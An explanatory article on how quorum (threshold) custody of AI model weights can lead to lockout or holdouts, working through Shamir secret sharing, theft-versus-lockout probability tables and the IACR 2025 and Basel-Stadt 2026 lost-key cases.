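# When keyholders can block access to AI model weights: lockout, holdouts and emergency recovery

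## What shared custody of model weights is, and how it can block its owners

A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines them as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. In a 2024 report on securing weights, the research organisation RAND described them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model and alter it.

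Nobody can recall such a copy. A company that offers its model over the internet can close a customer's account, but someone who has the file can use it without the company and pass on copies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the release of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, as irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can get past such a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on their own data. The same is true of a stolen copy, though the owner may not know it exists.

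Under quorum custody, a set number of keyholders must act together before anyone can use or copy the weights. This is meant to stop a thief, or the company's own leaders, from using the model alone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might seize power with AI, identifies insiders, especially senior executives, as the most significant threat. It suggests that access to versions of a model without guardrails could require permission from several parties, but acknowledges that many security measures of this kind could reduce productivity. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for two people to authorise critical operations on the most capable models. It also lists availability as a security aim, alongside confidentiality and integrity, so by its definition a company that cannot access its own model has suffered a security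 failure.

### Dividing a key

The usual way to protect a large file is to encrypt it and guard the key, which is short. Encrypting the key as well only creates another key to guard. Shamir (1979) explains in *How to Share a Secret* that if the owner keeps the key in one place, a single computer breakdown, sudden death or act of sabotage can make the data inaccessible, while keeping copies in several places gives a thief more chances to steal the key.

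Mechanical locks can solve this, but they are impractical. Shamir took up a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Any five scientists must lack the key to some lock, and each of the other six must have it, so the cabinet needs a separate lock for each of the 462 possible groups of five. Each scientist carries a key for every group that excludes him, which makes 252 keys.

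Shamir's own solution needs one number per person. In a k-of-n threshold scheme, a dealer divides a secret into n pieces, called shares, so that any k of them reveal the secret and any k − 1 reveal nothing at all about it. The 2-of-3 case takes only a straight line. Suppose the secret is 42. The dealer picks a slope at random, say 5, and so gets the line y = 42 + 5x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. The dealer then hands out the heights at three other points:

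- Ana gets the height at x = 1, which is 47.
- Ben gets the height at x = 2, which is 52.
- Chloe gets the height at x = 3, which is 57.

The dealer now destroys the line and the original secret. When Ana and Chloe meet, they can work out that the line climbs 10 over two steps, or 5 per step. They go back one step from Ana's 47 to recover the secret, 42. Any other pair can do the same, because exactly one line runs through any two points.

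Ben alone has one point, and countless lines pass through it. In ordinary arithmetic with a whole-number slope, he could still tell that the secret is even, because 52 minus the secret is twice the slope. Shamir prevents this by doing all the sums with remainders after division by a prime number larger than both the secret and n. If the prime is 101, every candidate secret from 0 to 100 fits Ben's share with exactly one slope. For instance, 41 fits with a slope of 56, since 41 + 2 × 56 = 153, which leaves a remainder of 52. Ben therefore faces 101 equally likely secrets, just as he did before he received his share. For higher thresholds, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, such as a parabola for k = 3, and the rest of the method stays the same.

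This guarantee holds against the rightful owner as well as a thief. If Ana and Chloe both lose their shares, Ben's share, 52, is compatible with every possible key, and no amount of computing will narrow the possibilities. A real key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all, so the encrypted weights are lost unless someone kept another copy.

While two shares survive, the remedy is easy. Shamir pointed out that the holders can change all the shares without changing the secret by choosing a new line that starts from the same height. With a slope of 9, the shares become 51, 60 and 69. An old share no longer works with a new one. Someone who combined Ana's old 47 with Ben's new 60 would calculate a slope of 13 and the wrong secret, 34. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, note that holders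 can refresh shares on a regular schedule, so that a thief who collects them slowly never has enough from the same set. The method depends on the holders erasing their old shares.

### Shares and approvals

A divided key is safe while it is unused. Ordinary decryption requires someone to put the key together, and whoever controls the machine at that moment can keep a copy. Shamir gave the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share of the key. A signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and is then supposed to destroy the key, but the executives have to trust that it does.

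Brandão and colleagues describe a stronger method, threshold cryptography, in which each party uses its share of the key to compute part of the result and the parties combine only those partial results, so the key never exists in one place. NIST is still collecting reference designs, and *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites submissions for signing, encryption, decryption and key generation. The method doesn't fully protect model weights, because decryption produces the weights themselves and leaves a readable copy on some computer, even though the key stays divided. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes addressing this with a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the model's computing inside itself and expose only a minimal interface.

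Many organisations keep the key whole instead of dividing it. They store it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it, and set the device or its software to act only after several people approve. Under Fortanix's *Group Quorum Policy*, for example, exporting a key can require approval from a predefined number of people. Thales sells modules that combine the two approaches, granting access only after several people present physical keys that carry shares of a divided secret.

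When a key exists only as shares, a court or chief executive can order people to hand theirs over, but if fewer than k shares survive, those people cannot rebuild the key. When the key is whole and a rule guards it, anyone who can change the rule or break into the device can reach the key, whether that is a locked-out owner or a thief. Designers therefore protect the rule as well. On the modules that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out, administrators can change the required number of approvals only with the approval of at least the number currently required, according to AWS documentation. If too many administrators have left, the rest cannot lower the number.

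### The blocking group

If b of the n keyholders are absent or refuse, n − b remain. Access is blocked when fewer than k remain, which happens once b reaches n − k + 1. Any set of n − k + 1 keyholders is therefore a blocking group.

| Scheme | Keyholders needed to open | Blocking group (n − k + 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 |

The two numbers in each row always add up to n + 1. If n is fixed, raising the number of keyholders a thief would have to corrupt by one lowers the number a saboteur would have to stop by one. Raising both numbers requires adding keyholders, and each new keyholder is one more person who could be bribed, hacked or lost. The likelihood of theft or lockout for a given k and n has to be calculated separately. Shamir favoured n = 2k − 1, where it takes as many people to block access as to open the weights.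 The smallest useful case is 2-of-3.

Brandão and colleagues point out that an n-of-n scheme, which needs every keyholder, gives the best possible secrecy and the worst possible availability. One of their examples is a random-number generator that needs a contribution from every party, where "a single bad party can boycott the output". To prevent lockouts, AWS recommends having at least two more officers than the required minimum. By the formula, n = k + 2 makes the blocking group three, so the organisation can lose any two officers and still operate.

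The formula counts shares, not people, and one person may hold several shares. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares and each vice-president two. In a 5-of-7 scheme, someone with three shares could not unlock the weights alone but could stop everyone else from doing so. The formula also doesn't account for what the keyholders have in common. If seven keyholders store their shares with the same company, they may lose all seven at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The scheme is then much weaker than the table suggests.

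### Four ways to be blocked

When Shamir proposed threshold schemes, he recommended them for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but warned in the next sentence that the members' veto power "can paralyze the activities of the group". A group could come to a halt for quite different reasons, as could the company in his cheque-signing example if all three executives' cards were needed.

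**Lockout.** One executive's card burns in a house fire. All three want to sign, and they cannot.

In a **holdout**, all three cards work, but one executive chooses not to use hers. She may think the payment is fraudulent or want a bonus first, or someone may be pressuring her.

**Deadlock** can occur even when everyone is present and willing to sign. For example, if a factory's cheques need three signatures and each executive insists on a different builder to repair the roof, no cheque will get enough signatures.

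**Captured keyholder.** One executive owes a competitor a lot of money, and the competitor now tells him what to sign. He still turns up and presents his card like the others.

Each failure needs a different remedy. A lockout requires a new share. In this company that would take a backup, because losing one card from a 3-of-3 scheme leaves too few shares to rebuild the key. If the company had issued a fourth card, it could have used the remaining three to create a new set. A new share would not resolve a deadlock, which calls for a better way of choosing, such as a default option or a casting vote. A captured keyholder has to be removed but is hard to detect, since someone who refuses on a competitor's orders can give the same reasons as someone who refuses on principle. The competitor can also use this executive both to block a cheque and as one of the keyholders needed to forge one.

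Holdouts are the awkward case because some refusals are legitimate. An executive who withholds her card to stop a fraudulent payment is doing what the company gave it to her for, while one who withholds it to get a bonus is abusing the scheme. The signing device can't distinguish these cases from each other or from a burned card, because it detects only that a card is missing.

### Getting round the missing keyholder

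Any procedure for bypassing a missing keyholder can also be used to bypass an honest one who objects. Suppose that after the fire, the company adopts a rule that two executives may have a new card made for a third who has gone missing. The rule works as intended if the third has died, but it works equally well if she refuses to sign a fraudulent cheque and the other two falsely report her missing.

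A recovery path restores access after shares or equipment are lost. An emergency path lets people act without the normal quorum of k keyholders when waiting would do harm. Neither is necessary when k keyholders are available and willing. Both exist for cases in which fewer than k will act, say r of them, so anyone who can trigger one faces an r-of-n scheme plus any further conditions the procedure imposes. If a further condition is a judge's order, the judge is in effect a keyholder. If the company stores a complete spare key in a bank vault, the scheme is 1-of-1 for anyone who can get into the vault.

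The company could announce the replacement card, wait a month and let anyone cancel it by objecting. This delay separates some of the cases, because a keyholder who opposes the replacement can object and one who has died cannot. But an attacker can pick the month the keyholder is in hospital, or intercept her mail. If every objection counts, the executive who wants a bonus can also block the replacement forever. If somebody may overrule objections, an honest keyholder's veto lasts only as long as that person respects it.

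A designer can accept the risk of lockout and provide no way around it. Cryptographers sometimes make a similar choice deliberately. Brandão and Peralta note that a security definition may let an attacker abort the protocol, because this makes confidentiality and integrity easier to achieve. There is a case for that choice with weights, since a company can dispute a forged cheque with its bank but cannot undo the theft of a model. A lockout, by contrast, may end, provided enough shares still exist. If they do not, and there is no recovery path, the owner has to train the model again. An owner unwilling to take that risk needs a recovery path. The path preserves the lock's protection only if abusing it is at least as hard as corrupting k keyholders.

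## Choosing the threshold: theft, lockout and the cost of an emergency path

The key that underpins the security of the internet's domain names has seven keyholders at each of two sites, and any three at a site can use it. Another seven keyholders are responsible for its backup, and four of them must act together. Steve Crocker, an internet pioneer, questioned these numbers in October 2021 at the *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), held by ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, remarking that "Everybody likes the number seven." He argued that designers should instead estimate how likely keyholders are to collude and how likely they are to be absent, set a limit on each probability, and calculate the threshold from those limits. He suggested a limit of one in a million or one in a billion for collusion, and one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 for a shutdown caused by absence.

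Crocker once tried a rough version of this for a single k-of-n scheme and found that "the numbers didn't match at all". The protection people might expect would require numbers "enormously bigger" than those in use. He didn't give his estimates or results, but the calculation is easy.

### Seven keyholders

Suppose that, when the owner needs the weights, each of seven keyholders is unavailable with probability a = 5% and corrupt with probability c = 2%. These rates are invented for illustration. Suppose also that all these events are independent, so that one keyholder's absence or corruption makes no other more likely, and that corrupt keyholders always find one another and pool their shares. A thief then needs at least k corrupt keyholders, and a lockout needs at least n − k + 1 unavailable ones, which is the blocking group. The binomial formula gives both chances:

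P(theft) = sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × c^j × (1 − c)^(n − j)

P(lockout) = sum, for j from n − k + 1 to n, of C(n, j) × a^j × (1 − a)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. For theft under 3-of-7, the largest term is the chance that exactly three keyholders are corrupt. There are 35 possible trios, each with a probability of 0.02³ × 0.98⁴, so the term is 0.0258%. Adding the chances of four or more corrupt keyholders brings the total to 0.026%.

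| Scheme | Theft | Lockout through absence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-of-7 | 0.026% (1 in 3,800) | 0.0006% (1 in 170,000) |
| 4-of-7 | 0.00053% (1 in 190,000) | 0.019% (1 in 5,200) |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0000065% (1 in 15 million) | 0.38% (1 in 270) |
| 7-of-7 | 1 in 780 billion | 30% |

Raising the threshold from 3-of-7 to 5-of-7 makes theft about 4,000 times less likely and lockout about 600 times more likely. No threshold with seven keyholders meets even the looser pair of Crocker's limits, one in a million for theft and one in 1,000 for lockout. With 4-of-7, the chance of theft is five times the limit, and with 5-of-7, the chance of lockout is nearly four times the limit.

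### Keyholders who refuse

The table understates the risk of lockout because it treats corrupt keyholders as still serving the owner. *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) distinguishes four states of a key. It is safe if only the owner can use it, lost if nobody can, leaked if both the owner and an attacker can, and stolen if only the attacker can. A keyholder who sells a copy of a share but still helps the owner has leaked the share. One who sells a copy and then refuses to help the owner has, in effect, made the share stolen, which contributes to both theft and lockout.

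If every corrupt keyholder also refuses to help the owner, each of the seven fails to help with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. The chance of theft stays the same, but the chance of lockout rises to 0.0029% for 3-of-7, 0.067% for 4-of-7, 0.93% for 5-of-7 and 39% for 7-of-7.

On these assumptions, the smallest scheme that meets Crocker's looser limits is 5-of-9, and the smallest that meets the stricter limits is 7-of-12. Both need more than seven people, though hardly "enormously" more. The number needed depends heavily on how reliable the keyholders are. If each had a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 20% chance of failing the owner, the stricter limits would require 18-of-34. Crocker may have had rates of about that size in mind.

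### One fault that reaches everyone

All these figures rely on independence, which engineers have long distrusted. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, break a common cause failure into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which is whatever the components share that exposes them all to it. Their examples of coupling factors include the same hardware, software, staff, procedures and location. If seven keyholders carry smart cards from one batch, a manufacturing defect is the root cause and the shared batch is the coupling factor.

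The usual way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a component's failure rate into an independent part and a shared part, and β is the fraction that is shared. The model assumes that a shared failure makes every component fail. Rausand and Lundteigen compare a safety system that needs one of its two channels to work with one that needs two of three. The independent terms in the two systems' formulas differ, but the common-cause term is the same, because the threshold makes no difference once every channel has failed.

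Now add to the seven keyholders a 0.5% chance of a fault that disables every share at once.

| Scheme | Lockout through absence or refusal | With a 0.5% common-cause failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-of-7 | 0.0029% | 0.50% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.067% | 0.57% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.93% | 1.4% |
| 7-of-7 | 39% | 40% |

At the lower thresholds, the shared fault is by far the most likely cause of lockout. Under 3-of-7 it is about 170 times as likely as all the other causes combined. Under 5-of-7 it raises an already large risk by about half. Recruiting more keyholders with the same defective card cannot bring the chance of lockout below 0.5%, so meeting Crocker's looser limit of one in 1,000 requires replacing the cards.

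The assumed 0.5% makes β about 9%, if we count only unavailability. That is high but within the range that Rausand and Lundteigen report for sensors and final elements such as valves, where a checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 produces values between 1% and 10%. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives lower estimates for pumps in American nuclear power plants. When a motor-driven pump in a group of two fails to start, the chance that both have failed from the same cause is about 1%, or 3.5% if the cause is environmental. Even if only 1% of the keyholders' 5% unavailability were shared, the resulting 0.05% would be about 17 times the rest of the lockout risk under 3-of-7.

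The remedy is to remove what the shares have in common. In its guidance on modelling such failures, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for groups of components with a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. An owner could check a list of keyholders in the same way for people who use the same card, bank or building.

### An emergency key for one officer

An owner worried about a 1.4% chance of lockout may be tempted by a simpler remedy: give one trusted officer, who is not among the seven, a complete key for emergencies. Suppose the officer is as honest as the others, with a 2% chance of being corrupt. A thief can now get in by corrupting either k keyholders or the officer. If t is the chance of theft through the keyholders alone, the total is

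1 − (1 − t) × (1 − 0.02)

which comes to 2.03% for 3-of-7 and 2.00% for each of the higher thresholds. The officer's key makes theft from the 5-of-7 scheme about 300,000 times more likely. The owner could raise the threshold to 7-of-7, or appoint a hundred keyholders and require all of them, and the chance of theft would still be 2%.

When a scheme has more than one access path, **a group of keyholders can get in if it can use any one of them.** The chance of theft is therefore at least as high as it is for the weakest path alone. Eyal writes a wallet, meaning the rule that controls a sum of cryptocurrency, as a list of key combinations joined by "or", and strikes out any combination that contains a shorter one. "Keys 1, 2 and 3, or keys 1 and 2" is the same wallet as "keys 1 and 2". An emergency rule that lets any two of the seven keyholders act makes every trio in a 3-of-7 scheme redundant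 in the same way. The scheme becomes 2-of-7, even if it is still documented as 3-of-7, and the chance of theft rises thirtyfold to 0.79%.

The union should cover every way to open the lock, including the backup, the manufacturer's service key and the administrator's power to edit the list of keyholders.

Lockout, by contrast, happens only when every path is closed. If the officer is unavailable or refuses 6.9% of the time, and keeps the emergency key somewhere the common fault cannot reach, the 5-of-7 scheme's chance of lockout falls from 1.4% to 0.1%. Most of that gain is possible with less risk of theft. Lowering the threshold to 4-of-7 protects about as well against absence and refusal as adding the officer does, and the chance of theft is 0.0005%, compared with 2% with the officer. The officer also protects against the common fault, but a panel of three outsiders, any two of whom can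 act, does this better and with less risk of theft. With the same rates, and with the panel's keys also out of the fault's reach, the chance of lockout falls to about 0.02% and the chance of theft is 0.12%. Theft is still some 18,000 times more likely than under 5-of-7 with no emergency path.

### What agreement costs

An owner still needs a way to choose a row of the table. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock considered the same problem for political decisions. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine someone who must choose a group's voting rule without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. This person faces two costs. The first is the harm from decisions the group makes against their wishes, which falls as more votes are required and reaches zero at unanimity, since nobody can then overrule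 them. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which grows as more votes are required and rises steeply near unanimity, where each member can hold out for a price. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason to expect the lowest point of the combined curve to fall at a simple majority, just above one half, though it might. Similarly, there is no reason to assume that a 4-of-7 threshold chosen out of habit sits at the lowest point.

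Their argument can be applied numerically to the seven keyholders by treating lockout as the harm from failing to agree. Moving from 3-of-7 to 4-of-7 reduces the chance of theft by 0.026 percentage points and increases the chance of lockout, including refusals, by 0.064 points. The move is worthwhile if a theft would do more than about 2.5 times as much damage as a lockout. Moving to 5-of-7 is worthwhile only if a theft would be about 1,600 times as bad, and to 6-of-7 only if it would be more than a million times as bad. The common-cause failure hardly affects these ratios because it adds nearly the same amount to every row.

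For the owner of a frontier model, the choice of threshold depends heavily on what a lockout would involve. If it means waiting a day for a keyholder's flight to land, theft of the weights could easily be 1,600 times as bad, and 5-of-7 is reasonable. If it means retraining the model from scratch, that ratio is much harder to defend, and I expect most owners would do better with 4-of-7 and a larger group.

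In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock concede that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only the effort of deciding mattered, but object that it risks harmful decisions. They consider it worse to let any member commit the whole group. For example, taxpayers lose less when one commissioner is in charge of road repairs than when every resident can order them at public expense. Similarly, giving one officer an emergency key creates a 2% chance of theft, and giving one to each of the seven keyholders would raise that chance to 13%.

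They expected a sensible group to have several rules, with near-unanimity for decisions that could ruin a member and lower thresholds for ordinary business. An owner of model weights could likewise require five keyholders to copy the weights and two to run the model. By the union rule, this works only if the two who run the model cannot copy the decrypted weights.

### Keys that fail in different ways

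Eyal searched for the best wallet for given chances of loss, leak and theft. A wallet succeeds if the owner can open it and the attacker cannot. If both can, Eyal counts it as a failure, because the two would bid against each other to have their transactions processed first. The reason to count shared access as a failure is even clearer for model weights, because the owner's access can't undo the theft once a thief has a copy.

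For up to five keys, Eyal had a computer check every possible rule. With more keys there are too many rules to check, so he used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of rules and keeps the better ones.

Adding a second key can make matters worse. If a key has a 1% chance of being lost, a 1% chance of being leaked and a 1% chance of being stolen, Eyal's formulas give a 3% chance of failure for a single key. With two such keys, the chance rises to about 4%, whether the owner requires both or accepts either. Requiring both doubles the exposure to loss, accepting either doubles the exposure to leaks, and both rules double the exposure to theft. With three keys, requiring any two cuts the chance of failure to about 0.2%. Eyal found that this common 2-of-3 arrangement is the best for three identical keys over a wide range of realistic rates.

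With four keys, the best rule often gives one key more weight than the others. When theft is a real possibility and a key is about as likely to be lost as leaked, it is better to accept either key 4 with any one other key, or keys 1, 2 and 3 together. This is a 3-of-5 scheme in which one person holds two shares. It resembles Shamir's example of a company president who holds several shares, except that here all four keys are equally reliable and any of them could be given the extra weight.

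The reason is that adding one key to an odd number doesn't increase the number of thefts the owner can withstand. Suppose theft is the only danger. Under 2-of-3, two stolen keys are enough to defeat the owner. Two are still enough after adding a fourth key, because under 2-of-4 the thief can open the wallet with them, and under 3-of-4 the owner cannot open it without them. With five keys and a threshold of three, the thief must steal a third. Likewise, an owner whose only fear is keyholders who both sell their shares and refuse to serve gains nothing by going from seven keyholders to eight.

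How keys fail matters as much as how often they fail. Eyal considered wallets with three keys, each with a 10% chance of a fault. When the only possible fault was loss, the best wallet failed 0.1% of the time, because the owner could accept any one key. When it was theft, the best wallet failed 2.8% of the time. Extra keys can also make up for less reliable ones. If each key has a 1% chance of theft, a wallet with seven keys that each have a 3% chance of loss fails about one-tenth as often as a wallet with three keys that each have a 1% chance of loss. An owner who can't find more very careful keyholders may therefore do well to add some moderately careful ones.

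### Collusion, time and missing data

Eyal assumed independent faults and left the case of two employees defecting together to future work. Correlated corruption raises the risk of theft, just as the defective cards raised the risk of lockout. If there is a 0.1% chance that one employer, government or criminal group gains control of five keyholders at once, theft from the 5-of-7 scheme becomes about 15,000 times more likely than the table suggests. Buchanan and Tullock similarly cautioned that their argument fails for groups with predictable, permanent coalitions.

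Adding people can also weaken security through their effect on one another. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards can backfire through common-mode error, through shirking, as each guard relies on the rest, and through overcompensation. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of these mechanisms, including common-mode error. Shirking may also occur in quorum custody if the fifth person to approve a request assumes that the first four have read it.

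Eyal's model also leaves out how keys change over time. It gives each key a single set of probabilities for the moment the owner wants to use the wallet. In *A Taxonomy of Access Control*, the security expert Bruce Schneier suggests a fuller version that assigns probabilities to the moves between Eyal's four states, such as when an attacker takes over an account and shuts out its user. If each keyholder has a 2% chance of becoming corrupt in a year, and nobody discovers or replaces the corrupt ones, each has a 9.6% chance of being corrupt after five years. The probability of theft from the 3-of-7 scheme is then 2.3%, nearly 90 times the figure in the table. Refreshing the shares makes old stolen copies useless, but it gives a corrupt keyholder a new share, so the owner has to replace keyholders as well.

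The 5% figure for absence covers both keyholders who are on holiday and keyholders who have lost their shares for good. Waiting helps only when the keyholder will return, so an owner who can wait a week should use a much lower figure than one who needs the weights within the hour.

The 2% figure for corruption has the weakest support. Crocker knew of no data from which to estimate collusion. The closest available evidence is probably research on workplace fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases and reports a median loss of $55,000 for a single perpetrator and $324,000 for three or more. So groups of insiders do collude, and costly frauds often involve them. But the study includes only detected and investigated frauds and doesn't count employees who had the opportunity to commit fraud and stayed honest, so it can't be used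 to estimate the probability that a given person will collude.

High thresholds magnify an error in that probability, because the formula raises the probability to the power k. If the true figure is 10% instead of 2%, theft from the 5-of-7 scheme is about 2,700 times more likely than the table shows, though still rare at 0.018%. With the officer's emergency key, the same error raises the chance of theft from 2% to 10%.

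Keyholder absence is easier to measure. Crocker pointed out that by 2021 the domain name system had more than a decade of attendance records, and any owner of model weights can start keeping their own. Shared failures are harder to measure, even for an industry that has collected reports for decades. Ma and colleagues counted 164 common-cause events at American nuclear plants from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and they warn that with so few failures, the rates are increasingly difficult to estimate.

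## Lost and unreadable keys: the IACR election of 2025 and the Basel-Stadt vote of 2026

A company that locks itself out of its own data has little reason to tell anyone, but election organisers have to because voters are waiting for a result. Two online votes failed publicly within four months. In the IACR election of 2025, a keyholder lost a key that had no spare. In the Basel-Stadt vote of 2026, officials had spares, but none of them worked.

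### Three trustees and one lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society of cryptographers, held an election in late 2025 for three directors and four officers. According to IACR (2025), voting ran from 17 October to 16 November on Helios, an online voting system that uses encryption to keep votes secret and let outsiders check the count. The three members of the election committee, Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Dario Fiore and Moti Yung, acted as trustees and each held one key.

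Each Helios trustee generates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, so there is no dealer of the kind Shamir described. The system combines the three public keys into one, which each voter's browser uses to encrypt the ballot. Helios can add up encrypted ballots without decrypting them, so the trustees need to decrypt only the totals.

Call the three trustees' private keys a, b and c. The combined public key is g^(a + b + c), where g is a fixed public number and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime. The encrypted total is a number that stands for the total, multiplied by a mask, g^(r(a + b + c)). The value r comes from random numbers that the browsers chose, and anyone can see g^r. Each trustee raises g^r to the power of their own private key. Multiplying the three results gives the mask, and dividing by the mask reveals the total.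 Without the third trustee, the other two can remove only g^(r(a + b)), so g^(rc) still hides the total.

After the vote closed, two trustees uploaded their results and the third did not. The association's announcement, reproduced in Gutmann's *When your security is too secure* (2025), said that one trustee had "irretrievably lost their private key" through an honest mistake. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) identified the trustee as Yung. Nobody had ever held the complete key, so there was no master copy.

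In principle, someone could have calculated the lost key, c, from Yung's public key, g^c, which was still available and matches only one value of c. By contrast, no amount of computing can replace a lost Shamir share. But the difficulty of working out c from g^c is what protects the ballots. If the association could have done it, so could anyone else who wanted to read its members' votes.

The announcement also explained that the rule required all three trustees so that no two of them could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes. heise online's *WTF* commented that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Their choice has some merit, because an association can repeat an election in a month but cannot restore the secrecy of a ballot that someone has read. Still, any one trustee can block decryption in a 3-of-3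 scheme, and the association had no procedure ready for the loss of a single file.

### What the new threshold gives up

The association voided the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that the association kept the same electoral roll and candidates, promised clearer written procedures for trustees, and adopted a 2-of-3 threshold. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla took his place.

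The rerun was hard to abuse as a recovery path in one important way, because it left the first set of ballots encrypted. But a trustee could abuse the power to cause a rerun. Any one of the three could originally void a month of voting by withholding a key, and the new rule raises that number to two.

Under the new 2-of-3 scheme, however, two trustees can decrypt votes without the third, which the original rule was meant to prevent. Gary Sturgess, a reader of Schneier on Security, asked whether this allowed the collusion that the association had wanted to stop. Abdalla was also the association's president, and his post was one of the seven up for election. A trustee with a stake in the result who wanted to read the ballots previously needed both colleagues to cooperate, and now needs only one.

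Another reader, Clive Robinson, proposed five trustees with a threshold of three. The effect of this proposal can be estimated using the invented rates applied earlier to keyholders of model weights, a 2% chance that each is corrupt and a 5% chance that each is unavailable.

| Scheme | Enough trustees collude | Lockout through absence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0008% (1 in 125,000) | 14% (1 in 7) |
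| 2-of-3 | 0.12% (1 in 840) | 0.73% (1 in 140) |
| 3-of-4 | 0.0032% (1 in 32,000) | 1.4% (1 in 71) |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0078% (1 in 13,000) | 0.12% (1 in 860) |

Moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 makes lockout about 20 times less likely but collusion about 150 times more likely. Robinson's scheme makes both less likely than 2-of-3 does, and it still prevents any two trustees from reading the votes. It requires two more people who can look after a key, which may be the harder part. Ben Adida, who built Helios, said after the failure that "managing keys and managing secret keys is the hardest part of this".

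### Three sticks in Basel

The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt did have backups. It was one of the first three cantons to use Swiss Post's current online voting system, in June 2023. By March 2026, about 10,300 of its citizens living abroad and 30 residents with disabilities could vote online.

The canton was due to decrypt their votes on four national proposals on the weekend of 8 March 2026. On Thursday 5 March, during a preparatory step, officials found that they might not be able to, and told the federal government. The canton informed the public at 4 p.m. on Friday and had given up by Saturday evening. In Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026), cantonal spokesperson Marco Greiner said that officials had tried three USB sticks, "all with the correct code, but none of them worked". He found this very strange because the people doing the work had done it successfully countless times.

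The cantonal chancellery had described these sticks only three months earlier in *Hardware und Infrastruktur* (Staatskanzlei des Kantons Basel-Stadt, 2025). According to the document, each ballot has two passwords, one for an administrative board and one for an electoral board. The software uses them to generate the keys that encrypt and decrypt the votes. Officials store the passwords and their backups on separate encrypted sticks that open only with a PIN. They give the sticks to different people so that the passwords come together only for decryption.

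So the sticks held the passwords from which officials could recreate the decryption key, not the key itself or any votes. The encrypted votes were intact. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery*, by a security researcher who leads the rankings in Swiss Post's programme for reporting bugs, reached a similar conclusion from the system's published code. The passwords must be at least 24 characters long, and the software wipes them from the computer after using them. A random password of that length, drawn from the 94 characters on a standard keyboard, has more than 10^47 possible values, far too many to guess.

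Basel's arrangement amounted to a 2-of-2 scheme with copies. Copies make a lockout less likely only if they protect both passwords, since working copies of one are useless if every copy of the other fails. The Basel document doesn't specify how many sticks carried each password, so the failure of fewer than three may have been enough to block the count. *E Voting Risikoportfolio*, a list of risks from Kanton Thurgau, which also uses the system, describes the opposite danger, that one person who receives both passwords can decrypt the ballot box.

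The federal statement mentioned one faulty portable storage device, while Greiner mentioned three faulty sticks. In Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Interpellation Nr. 24 (März 2026) betreffend «USB-Gate»* (2026), the parliamentarian Luca Urgese asked the cantonal government which account was right, what was wrong with the sticks and whether there was a backup.

IT experts tried several times to read the sticks, and the canton called in Swiss Post for help. The canton then delayed publishing the result until 21 March, the last possible date, in case someone managed to read them, but nobody did. Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (2026), the official final result, states in a footnote that officials did not count 2,048 unreadable electronic votes.

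### Voters without a second chance

IACR members voted again after a month's delay. In Basel-Stadt, the e-voting channel failed with two days left to vote, and most of its users lived abroad. Slashdot's *Swiss E-Voting Pilot Can't Count 2,048 Ballots After USB Keys Fail* reports that the canton encouraged them to deliver a paper vote. One voter abroad asked for replacement papers as soon as she heard about the failure, but the canton told her it was too late. Christine D'Souza, a former member of the cantonal parliament who lives just across the French border, stood outside the city hall on voting day with a sign that read "My vote doesn't count".

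Some people may have cast votes into the locked electronic ballot box after officials knew about the problem. The canton reported about 1,800 electronic votes on Friday and 2,048 on Saturday. Urgese asked why the canton had not closed online voting, or at least posted a warning there.

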